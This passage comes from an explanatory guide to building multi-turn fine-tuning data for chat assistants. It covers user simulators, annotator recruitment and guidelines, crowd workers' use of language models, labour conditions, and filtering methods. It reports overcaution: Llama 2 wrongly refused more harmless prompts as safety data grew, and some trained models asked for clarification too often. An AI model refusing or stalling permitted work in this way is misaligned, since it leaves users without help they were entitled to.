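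Training the simulator on real user messages makes its feedback more like that of real users. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the feedback labels would have to change category to match real users, and found 6.7% for UserLM, which was trained this way, and about 45% for GPT-4o-mini. UserLM had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of many of the test conversations. It also has faults, such as sometimes dropping the user role and introducing itself as a customer service agent.

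The difference between simulators also affects the assistants trained with them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants with simulators using reinforcement learning. People preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to one trained with a role-playing model 57% of the time.

Simulators can also be too efficient. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) describes capable simulators that complete a complicated task in a single turn. The remedy is to give the simulator a goal that it reveals gradually. But after Beam was trained with simulated users who held back information, it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, which the developers had to penalise.

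Real users often ask for corrections. *PersonaForge* (2026) analyses 16,000 sessions with AI agents, most of which had several turns. The user explicitly asked for a correction in 38.7% of the multi-turn sessions.

### Later turns that don't need the earlier ones

An eight-turn conversation can consist of eight separate questions. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 count the user messages that need earlier context, for example because they contain a pronoun or leave something out. ShareGPT averaged 4.62 such messages per conversation, while UltraChat, in which ChatGPT played the user, averaged 1.45. Their Parrot data, generated with a simulator trained on ShareGPT, averaged 3.42.

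However, Parrot's advantage over UltraChat comes from its longer conversations, which averaged 8.71 turns against UltraChat's 3.85. Excluding first messages, which have nothing to refer to, about 44% of Parrot's user messages needed context, compared with 51% in UltraChat and 81% in ShareGPT. In the published example, Parrot's trained simulator did ask more natural questions than ChatGPT. After a question about actors who began on Broadway, it asked about one of them and how she had done at the Academy Awards. ChatGPT had been instructed to use pronouns and leave words out, but it mostly said how impressive the actors were.

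Planning for a later turn to depend on an earlier one is more reliable than leaving it to chance. *Jais 3* (2026), which documents an Arabic-centred model, describes a planner that places an anchor in an early turn and a final request that depends on the anchor without repeating it. The anchor may be an instruction, a fact about the user, a version of a document or a commitment the assistant has made. For example, if the user mentions a nut allergy in the second turn and asks for a birthday cake recipe in the sixth, a reply that includes almonds fails.

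*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) scores existing conversations by averaging two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how strongly the turns connect to earlier ones, and the second is one minus a measure of how much new material they introduce. A developer can rank conversations by this score and keep more of the high-scoring ones, although a useful change of subject would lower a conversation's score.

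### A small coverage plan

Setting quotas in advance keeps the conversations that are easiest to generate from filling the dataset. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports proportions from multi-turn WildChat conversations that can serve as a starting point. Of the user messages after the first, about 55% made a new request, 36% gave feedback and asked for another attempt, 7% asked for another attempt without giving feedback, and 2% were positive feedback. "New request" is a broad category that includes asking for a different translation on the same theme. WildChat can also guide conversation length, since Suh and colleagues report that five user turns cover 91% of its conversations.

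A first batch of 1,000 conversations might use these quotas. The topics are only examples, and a developer with real traffic should replace them.

| Topic | 1 user turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 5 turns | 9 turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 39 | 78 | 65 | 52 | 26 | 260 |
| Facts and explanations | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Code and data | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
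| Planning and everyday advice | 21 | 42 | 35 | 28 | 14 | 140 |
| Study and maths | 15 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Health, law and money | 15 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

Every topic gets the same mix of conversation lengths, so that the long conversations aren't all about code. Excluding the first message in each conversation, the batch contains 2,400 user messages, which the developer could divide as follows.

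| Kind of follow-up | In WildChat's proportions | In this plan |
|---|---|---|
| New request that relies on an earlier turn | 1,330, including those that stand alone | 850 |
| New request that stands alone | Included above | 350 |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 870 | 950 |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 160 | 200 |
| Positive feedback | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,400 |

In about 200 of the 950 messages with feedback, the user could propose a change and then drop it, which models are known to handle poorly. No template should supply more than three opening prompts. The developer would hold back 100 conversations for testing, all from users whose prompts don't appear in the other 900.

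## Recruiting, instructing and checking the people who write

Quotas like these determine the user's side of each conversation, but someone still has to write the assistant's replies or correct a model's drafts. Two careful people will write quite different replies to the same context unless the developer has told them what to aim for.

### Choosing the writers

Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They assessed candidates in four ways:

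- The researchers labelled prompts and replies that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and measured how often a candidate's labels matched theirs.
- Candidates ranked several model replies to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7.
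- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two measures and a score of 6 out of 7 for writing, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgment to make the final choice. They included the self-assessment because they wanted a team that could spot sensitive material in many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group.

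The screening was an odd test for people who would mostly write ordinary replies. Three of its four measures concerned sensitive content, but contractors marked only 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, against 6.9% of the reward-model prompts. It isn't clear that screening made people more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. The second group only judged replies, so the comparison can't show whether screening improved the writing.

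*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests that Meta gave candidate annotators. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second combined questions on sensitive topics, ranking exercises and two written answers. In the third, candidates graded and ranked replies, and had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote replies, which needed an average grade above 4. Such high pass marks produce consistent data, but they also select people who share the team's taste, including any bad habits.

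By 2026, an applicant's first interview is often with an AI model. At Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, applicants answer an AI interviewer's questions about their field, and staff then review the result, according to Fortune (2026). The Turkish news site Bianet reported in October 2026 that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, and that people with PhDs who had failed to get a contract could see no pattern in who got one.

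### What a guideline has to settle

A guideline is most useful where sensible writers would disagree. Ouyang and colleagues published instructions for judging finished models, but these also cover most of the questions a writer faces.

| Difficulty | What the InstructGPT instructions asked for |
|---|---|
| The user only implies the task | Infer it. If the prompt is the opening line of a story about a frog, continue the story |
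| The request is too confusing to answer | Ask for clarification and explain what is confusing |
| The answer could be any length | Don't ramble or repeat information from the question |
| The question rests on a false premise | Correct it. Asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the assistant should answer that she didn't |
| Details are missing | Don't invent them. A reply to a real email shouldn't offer to meet next weekend, though a letter to Socrates can make up its own setting |

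The researchers asked the people who wrote the demonstrations to infer the user's intent as well as they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Skipping avoids wild guesses, but it also removes prompts for which the best reply is a clarifying question, so the model sees fewer examples of asking one. A developer who wants the model to ask such questions should have writers write them, and let writers skip only prompts that make no sense at all. The developer should also balance these examples with clear requests, since the models in *Found in Conversation* learned to wait too often.

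The instruction "Don't ramble" is hard to apply without examples. A writer would learn more from two sample replies to the same request, one of them marked as too long.

### When helpfulness and safety conflict

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The researchers didn't do this because the right amount of refusal depends on the product, and because the model might also have refused innocent requests.

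For Llama 2, Meta's writers instead had to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic reply. A safe reply would address any immediate danger, then explain the risks, then add further information if possible. Meta's risk categories included unqualified financial, medical and legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for help with a budget and mentions having $4,000 in savings, all of it for the deposit on a flat in March. Two messages later, the user asks how to put the whole $4,000 into one company's shares before it announces its results on Thursday. A writer who puts helpfulness first might produce this demonstration:

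> You'll need a brokerage account with the money already in it, as a new transfer may not clear in time.
>
> 1. You'll need to check what time the results are due. If it's before the market opens on Thursday, you'll have to buy by Wednesday's close.
> 2. I'd use a limit order, which sets the highest price you're willing to pay.
> 3. You can divide $4,000 by that price to see how many shares you can buy, leaving a little for fees.
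>
> This is your deposit, so it's worth deciding now what you'd do if the shares fell.

A writer following Meta's rule might produce this one:

> I'd keep the deposit out of this. You need all of it in March, and a share price can drop sharply on the day a company reports its results, even good ones. A 20% fall would leave you $800 short, with little time to save it again.
>
> If the company interests you, you could wait and invest money you won't need for several years. A fund that holds many companies would depend much less on one announcement.

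Both writers remembered the deposit from the first message, and both replies are competent. A model trained on the first reply learns to answer the question and leave the decision to the user, while one trained on the second learns to withhold the steps and argue against the plan. If a dataset contains both kinds of reply with nothing to explain the difference, the model has no consistent rule to learn.

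The first reply might also have lost under InstructGPT's evaluation rule. Under that rule, a much more helpful reply could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes. High-stakes examples included loan applications and legal advice, and losing a housing deposit seems similar enough to count. A contractor could therefore follow the training rule and write a reply that they would later have to mark down.

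Meta's approach had a different drawback. Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a kind of sweet. As they added more safety data to the training set, the share it wrongly refused rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary prompts, wrong refusals never exceeded about 0.05%, so the problem was mostly confined to requests containing alarming words.

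### One reply from start to finish

In the format that Scale AI documents for its SFT tasks, the writer sees a model's reply and supplies a better one. Suppose a user is planning a vegetarian dinner for six and has agreed a menu with the assistant. The user then says that two guests have dropped out and asks for a shopping list. The model's list covers the right dishes, but the quantities are for six and it includes Parmesan. The work might go like this:

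1. The writer reads the whole conversation and notes what still applies, which is the menu, the vegetarian diet and the new number of guests, four.
2. The writer decides whether the request is clear enough to answer. It is, but if the user had written only that "some" guests had dropped out, the best reply might have been to ask how many.
3. The writer checks the facts. Traditional Parmesan contains animal rennet, so it isn't vegetarian.
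4. The writer rates the model's reply on qualities such as instruction following, truthfulness and tone. This one would do badly on the first and well on the last.
5. The writer produces a list for four people, with a vegetarian hard cheese and a few words to explain the swap. If this is a rewrite of the model's reply, the record carries a label that says so.
6. The writer explains why the new reply is better.
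7. A reviewer reads the conversation and the new reply, then approves it, fixes small errors or sends it back with feedback.

Besides providing a demonstration, the human reply can be paired with the model's as a comparison, and the ratings show what was wrong. But the writer starts from the model's idea of the answer, and can easily correct the quantities and the cheese without noticing that a list sorted by supermarket aisle would have been more useful.

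Rushed writers are most likely to skip checking facts, because a reviewer can spot a spelling mistake at a glance but has to repeat the research to find a factual error. Meta's reviewers approved a reply if it was consistent with the earlier conversation, followed the instructions, contained no writing errors and stayed out of the prohibited categories. The criteria didn't include factual accuracy, although Meta had asked its writers to be truthful.

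### Changing standards, uneven expertise and time limits

While contractors were writing for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues amended confusing or inconsistent instructions and changed the labels that the contractors filled in. They dropped the label "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Meta also kept revising its safety guidelines as it identified new risks. These revisions were probably improvements, but any earlier demonstrations left in the dataset still train the model to follow the old rules.

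Standards can also drift while the guidelines stay the same. After reading a hundred replies that end with an offer of further help, a writer may start to think every reply needs one. A developer can watch for both problems by recording the guideline version with each demonstration and regularly mixing in a few replies with known grades to check whether they still get the same grades.

Contractors also need somewhere to ask questions. The InstructGPT researchers answered them in a shared chat room, where everyone could see the answers. Victoria (not her real name), a communications expert, told Bianet that on her project for a leading AI lab, the rubrics kept changing, team leaders rarely replied to requests for clarification, and some had written "Don't tag me!" on their profiles.

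Good instructions don't give a writer knowledge of the subject. In 2023 training documents, Google asked the contractors who rated its Bard chatbot to judge the accuracy of recommended doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. They were also told that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Google told Fortune (2023) that its testing, training and feedback processes were rigorous and that it didn't rely on the raters alone.

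Calling workers experts doesn't guarantee expertise. Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's AI. According to Futurism, which cites internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases were still paid. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, and recommend checking the data even when a vendor has supplied it. Buying a small batch from each vendor first would limit the loss if the data is poor.

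Even a real expert needs enough time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a Google rater named Sawyer, who had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. On Victoria's project, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. A writer who spends five extra minutes confirming a dose may then lose the fee for the whole task, so it is financially safer to accept the model's answer or ask another chatbot.

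### Writers who paste in a model's answer

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how often crowd workers use language models to write for them. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions, then applied it to 46 new summaries from the workers.

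The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 when the researchers required a probability of 98%. These two counts give their estimate of 33 to 46%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier judged all five to be human. Pasting alone is weak evidence that a summary is synthetic, because many workers pasted in parts of the abstract and rearranged them. In 13 summaries, workers had pasted text, but the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length. These were more suspicious, and the classifier flagged 10 of them at the 98% threshold.

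The evidence is fairly convincing for this task, but the sample is tiny. Even at the stricter threshold, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 45%. Summarising a technical text for a dollar is also a nearly ideal job for a chatbot, so the rate may be lower for tasks it does badly.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the rate of model use at around 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers asked not to use a model contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A developer who bans models may therefore get demonstrations that are more varied but look worse to a reviewer.

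More recent figures are shares of people rather than of answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written ones. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

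The 44 researchers mostly relied on weak clues to detect AI use. Nearly two-thirds mentioned an AI-like style, and the same number mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five used automated detectors, which are unreliable. More than half excluded the suspect answers, but 13.6% kept at least some of them without special treatment. Nine of Velutharambath and colleagues' own 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

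When a writer pastes in a model's reply, the developer pays for human work but gets the output of an unknown and possibly weaker model. The developer may then use that text as the human standard for judging other replies. Developers now generate most demonstrations with models on purpose, but when they do, they can choose the model, write its instructions and filter the results.

Blocking copy and paste isn't practical when the task is to improve a model's reply, because writers have good reason to reuse parts of it. The overlap check that Veselovsky and colleagues used would be easier to adapt. If a long pasted passage matches neither the conversation nor the reply on the screen, a reviewer can ask where it came from. Mercor monitors its contractors more directly. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal story from January 2026, it requires them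 to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI, which a spokeswoman said some had done.

### From writing replies to writing criteria

Meta stopped collecting SFT demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540, after finding that the model's own replies were often as good as those its annotators wrote. It then put more of the annotators' effort into comparing replies. By 2026, the experts that AI companies hire were writing many of the prompts and the criteria for grading replies.

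*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of an article from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a typical job of this kind. A pseudonymous writer called Katya joined a Mercor project after losing her content marketing work to AI. Several hundred people on the project wrote prompts, then an ideal reply to each prompt, and then a detailed list of what made the reply ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The ideal reply could still serve as a demonstration, but writing it also helps the expert notice what belongs on the list.

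The article attributes the change to the lack of an automatic test for most professional work. A program can check code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work looks like.

Some experts still write replies, but mainly where the model goes wrong. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She writes some prompts as a worried parent might, asking whether a child with a cough needs a doctor, and others in the jargon of a hospital intake form. If the model's answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one. Mercor's experts consult others in their field before they settle on a rubric.

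This works less well when the experts disagree. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that people differ too much in what they find funny, and that the company would need experts who knew how humour varied from place to place.

### Pay, conditions and complaints

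Pay depends heavily on the field. Mint reported hourly rates of up to $45 for a video editor, $150 for poets and $250 for a dermatologist. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

The top rates give a misleading idea of what people earn. Foody told CNN that Mercor pays out more than $1 million a day, and 科技迷M reports the company's figure of about 30,000 people working on its platform each week. If both figures describe roughly the same period, the average is at least $230 per person per week, or about five hours' work at $45 an hour. This rough estimate suggests that for many people this is a side job, though not necessarily by choice.

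Many of the complaints are about unpredictable work. Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the rent on a new flat. Victoria went from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, after the project's workforce tripled. She spent much of that time refreshing the page, unpaid, hoping a task would appear. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex, whom Bianet calls Deniz, had lower pay but better team leaders and steadier work, until his team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over.

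Others object to surveillance and to the material they have to review. Sawyer had to review violent and sexual content, although neither the job title nor the description had mentioned it. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring, psychological harm and its classification of workers as contractors. The same month, workers sued Mercor over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Surge AI, another supplier, faces claims of wage theft.

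In public, the companies mostly respond to the fear of replacement. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that many of its experts already see AI as inevitable in their field, but that this doesn't mean people will run out of meaningful work. Foody argues that making everyone ten times more productive would help cure cancer and solve climate change. In these statements, neither of them discusses unpaid waiting or projects that end without warning.

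When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors, the 19 who replied mostly enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and valued their contact with the researchers, though some found the tasks repetitive. The contractors were a small group who could ask the project's designers questions. A supplier that triples a team in a few weeks and then disbands it can't easily offer that access, and it also loses the people who have just learned to apply the guidelines.

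## Selecting, editing and rejecting demonstrations

Even a consistent, well-briefed team writes some replies that are unfit for training, and so does every model. The developer has to decide which replies to keep, edit or reject, and how many good ones are enough.

### A thousand careful examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for a small dataset in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They reasoned that fine-tuning mainly teaches format and style.

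| Source of the examples | Number | Average reply, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories and poems written to a prompt | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |

The researchers spent much of their effort selecting examples. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they took the top answer to a popular question if it had a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They went through Reddit posts by hand because users there often vote for jokes. They also wrote 200 replies themselves in a single tone, which had improved the model in early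 tests.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with other models' on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and OpenAI DaVinci003's in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is better evidence about the data, because both models used the same base model. Workers generally preferred LIMA's replies to Alpaca's, even though Alpaca had trained on 52 times as many examples.

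Zhou and colleagues ran smaller tests on a 7-billion-parameter model to find out why. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each set, filtering for quality raised the average grade ChatGPT gave the model's answers by half a point on a scale of 1 to 6. Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which nearly all ask how to do something, though Zhou and colleagues concede that the two sources differ in other ways. Adding examples without adding variety helped very little.

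A thousand examples cover rare behaviours thinly. Only 13 of LIMA's training prompts called for a full or partial refusal, and the model answered just 6 of 10 malicious test prompts safely. LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though its training set contained none, but Zhou and colleagues report a dramatic improvement after they added 30 handmade dialogues. The number of examples a developer needs therefore probably depends on the behaviour, and a few dozen that target a weakness may help more than thousands of general ones. Careful handpicking is also not the only way to get a thousand good examples, since a smaller model later did better when trained on the longest Alpaca replies than on LIMA's data.

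### What a check of 180 examples can support

Touvron and colleagues started from public instruction data when building Llama 2, but found that much third-party material lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand from their own vendors instead. They report that results notably improved, but give no figure for the gain.

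*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* describes a manual check of 180 examples, made before the team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. The team compared annotators' replies with samples from the fine-tuned model. To their surprise, the samples were often competitive, so they moved annotators from writing replies to comparing model outputs.

A check of 180 examples can support a rough claim about typical replies. If half the model's samples had been as good as the human ones, the 95% margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points. The check is much worse at finding rare faults. A fault that occurs in one reply in a hundred has about a 16% chance of not appearing in a sample this size. The check also can't cover requests that nobody thought to include.

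A model's reply can read as well as a person's and still be less useful for training. A model already tends to write its own replies, so training it on them unselected may teach it nothing. In early experiments, Meta found in 2024 that training Llama 3 405B on its own coding output didn't help and could make it worse, although smaller Llama 3 models did gain from a larger model's answers. The developers then ran the 405B model's generated code, fed any errors back to the model, and kept only conversations whose final code passed every check.

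Meta's decision to move its annotators still looks right, because it depended only on the claim that writing more ordinary replies was no longer the best use of their time. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) is a newer comparison on a narrow task, answering customer reviews on behalf of a business. Human judges preferred a fine-tuned model's answer for 50.0% of positive reviews and the human answer for 38.7%, and called the rest a tie. For negative reviews, they also clearly preferred the model's answers. But the human answers came from managers, who weren't writing demonstrations and had no annotation guidelines.

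### Correcting a conversation one message at a time

An annotator who compares two drafts may find that both are bad. Meta's 2024 procedure for teaching Llama 3 to use tools allowed for this:

1. The model writes two candidate messages for the same context. Each may be a tool call or a comment on what a tool returned.
2. The annotator picks the better message or, if both have major problems, edits one of them.
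3. The chosen or edited message joins the context, and the conversation continues from there.

The annotator can't rank or change what the tools return.

Suppose a bakery owner uploads a spreadsheet of invoices and asks how much the business spent on flour in March. One candidate message calls a tool to add up every flour invoice since January. The other calls it to add up the March invoices for flowers instead of flour. The annotator edits the first message to cover only March, and the tool returns €412. When the owner asks how that compares with February, the assistant looks up February's total, €398, and answers that the bakery spent €14 more in March.

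Without the edit, the tool returns €1,236, the total for three months, and the assistant reports it as the figure for March. Asked about February, it correctly finds €398 and concludes that spending has tripled. The owner is alarmed and asks why, and the assistant looks for a price rise or a bulk order to explain an increase that never happened. Each later reply is reasonable given the earlier ones, so an annotator who sees only the last two candidates may have to choose between two explanations of the same false fact. If the demonstration ends without correcting the error, it teaches the model to reason from numbers it hasn't checked.

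Editing goes faster when the drafts are nearly right, so Meta first taught the model basic tool use by fine-tuning it on synthetic examples from its earlier versions. Annotators began with single-turn tasks, then moved to tool use in conversations, and finally to data analysis and multi-step tasks. In ordinary chat, they could also improve the reply they preferred by editing it or telling the model what to change, which gave Meta an extra ranked reply for reward modelling.

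A program can do the same job when it can test the answer. In the coding data, about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model fixed them after receiving the error messages.

Correcting every message is laborious. Conversations in Beam's multi-turn tool tasks averaged around 13 turns and 30 tool calls, so a person would have to make dozens of judgments to produce one demonstration. Developers therefore leave most of the checking to programs and judge models.

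### How current filters work

Reflection AI checked whole traces, which are full records of conversations, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. For traces generated from its own reinforcement learning tasks, the company kept at most three per task, and only those that earned full reward, passed all the graders and fitted into 64,000 tokens.

| Check | What a trace needed | What would fail in the bakery conversation |
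|---|---|---|
| Structure | Reasoning on every assistant turn, known tools, valid arguments, one result per call | The assistant calls a spreadsheet tool that doesn't exist |
| Grounding | Facts that match the tools' output | The tool returns €412 and the assistant reports €421 |
| Instruction following | Compliance with what the assistant was told to do | The owner wants one figure and gets a report on suppliers |
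| Conduct | No pasted raw output, no useless or repeated calls | The assistant pastes in every invoice, or runs the same sum twice |

A program can do the structural check, while the others need a judge model. Several checks are needed because each one misses many errors. For example, the sum that ran from January to March is a valid call, the assistant reports the result exactly, and it makes no unnecessary calls. The error is sure to be caught only if a judge compares the query with the owner's question, or if the task has a known answer.

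Some of the open-source traces contained no reasoning, so Reflection AI generated reasoning for them afterwards and used a grader to check that it fitted the action. The check matters because reasoning written to justify a known action can easily sound plausible even though it would never have led to that action.

The developers filtered ordinary chat separately. They removed replies that leaked the developer's hidden instructions for no good reason, and replies with text in other languages, since they were training Beam mainly for English. They also audited questions that needed live data or a missing tool, and removed replies in which the model guessed. If a user asks whether the pharmacy on the corner is open today, "Yes, until six" is a bad demonstration even if it's true, because the model couldn't check the opening hours, and training on the reply would make the model more likely to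 make things up.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different division of labour, for a family of small models that run on phones and laptops. People looked at a sample from each candidate dataset and judged its quality and variety. If the dataset passed, the rest of the work was automatic:

1. Several judge models scored the replies for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with stricter thresholds for some sources than others.
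2. Programs removed malformed examples, then refusals and unhelpful replies, then clichés and overused phrases.
3. Further programs removed exact copies, near copies and examples that meant much the same thing. This last group accounted for the largest cut.
4. A final check removed anything too close to the test questions.

At Liquid AI, people judge whole datasets instead of individual replies, so a small team can supervise 5.39 million examples from 67 sources, or 9.24 million from 79 sources for the largest model. The company adopted LIMA's concern for quality and variety, but not its limit of about a thousand examples. Liquid AI's human screen has the same weakness as Meta's check of 180 examples, since a sample usually misses rare faults.

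Filters from different companies can also conflict. Reflection AI wanted Beam to learn the honest reply "I can't check today's opening hours", but a filter that looks for refusal wording could delete it. A developer who combines both methods should read the replies that the refusal filter removes.

Replies that had won a comparison made up about 8.2% of the SFT mixture for Liquid AI's smaller models (roughly 440,000 examples) and 5.3% for the largest (roughly 490,000). Liquid AI reused them to bring SFT closer to what the later preference training would reward. Since winning doesn't make a reply correct, this is safest when the winners also have to pass an accuracy check.

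For Llama 3, Meta rated examples with a reward model and, separately, by asking Llama to grade them. The two ratings often disagreed, and Meta got the best results on an internal test by keeping examples that either one rated highly. For code, Meta at first kept only replies with perfect marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mostly because this filter removed the hardest prompts, which rarely had perfect replies. Meta then brought back some of those prompts by revising their replies until they passed.

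Other faults appear only across the dataset as a whole. One apology is harmless, but a model trained on thousands of them will apologise too often. Meta looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted how often they appeared in its data.

### Choosing turns or choosing conversations

Most selection methods score one request and one reply at a time, so they can miss problems that span several turns. If the fifth reply in a conversation repeats the advice in the second, a grader who sees each reply alone may give both full marks, even though the user learned nothing new from the fifth.

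*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* proposes MDS, a two-stage method for scoring whole conversations. To cover many kinds of request, MDS turns each user message into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning), averages the vectors for each conversation, and sorts the conversations into 1,000 groups. Within each group, it picks conversations one by one. Each candidate's score is half its similarity to the centre of the group, minus half its similarity to the closest conversation already chosen. MDS keeps the top half of each group.

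A small judge model then rates each answer in the remaining conversations from 0 to 2 on whether it has the right form, such as steps for a troubleshooting question, and MDS drops conversations that average below 1. The judge also lists the entities, or particular things, that each answer names. MDS scores the answer by adding the share of these entities that the user has mentioned to the share that no earlier answer contained. If an answer names four entities, three of which the user has mentioned and two of which are new to the assistant's answers, it scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. The conversations with the highest averages in each group make up the final set.

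The researchers selected 10,000 conversations from Baize, a public set of 54,456, and fine-tuned two models on them. They repeated this with rival methods, adapting those designed for single turns by combining the scores of all the turns in a conversation. The table gives each method's average rank (lower is better) among the ten options, across 12 measures on three multi-turn tests.

| Selection method | What it scores | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
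|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | Whole conversations | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| CC-Score | Whole conversations | 4.58 | 4.75 |
| DialScore | Whole conversations | 6.00 | 4.67 |
| Simple statistics | Whole conversations | 7.00 | 5.67 |
| SuperFiltering | Single turns | 4.92 | 5.33 |
| Rethinking | Single turns | 5.50 | 5.75 |
| ZIP | Single turns | 5.58 | 6.17 |
| Random choice | Nothing | 6.92 | 5.58 |
| All the data | Nothing | 5.67 | 7.25 |
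| No fine-tuning | Nothing | 5.00 | 7.25 |

MDS easily outperforms the other methods, but looking at the whole conversation isn't enough to explain its lead. DialScore, which asks a model to rate a whole conversation from 1 to 10, did worse than every single-turn method on Llama 3 and better than all of them on Qwen3. MDS adds grouping and specific checks. Its score for covering the right entities on TopDial, a task-oriented test, fell from 0.173 to 0.145 without the groups and to 0.148 without the check on form.

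The differences behind the ranks are also small. On MT-Eval, a general multi-turn test, a judge scored Llama 3 at 8.04 out of 10 before any fine-tuning, 8.09 after training on all the data and 8.16 after training on the MDS selection. Fine-tuning did harm on TopDial, where the judge's score for Qwen3 fell from 7.71 to 7.14 with all the data and to 7.32 with the MDS selection. The advantage of MDS was somewhat clearer late in a conversation. After the tenth turn of MT-Eval, it scored 0.554 for entity coverage, compared with 0.538 for ZIP.

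The researchers also asked GPT-4o to look for errors in conversations that MDS chose and a rival method didn't, and vice versa. The MDS conversations were error-free more often, by 6.9 percentage points on average, and they drifted off the subject less and made fewer unsupported claims. Contradictions were about as common in both sets. The researchers suspect this is because MDS keeps longer and richer conversations, which offer more chances for contradiction. Contradictions would also be hard to detect with the entity score, because a recipe that gives chicken to the vegetarian guest still mentions the chicken and the guest.

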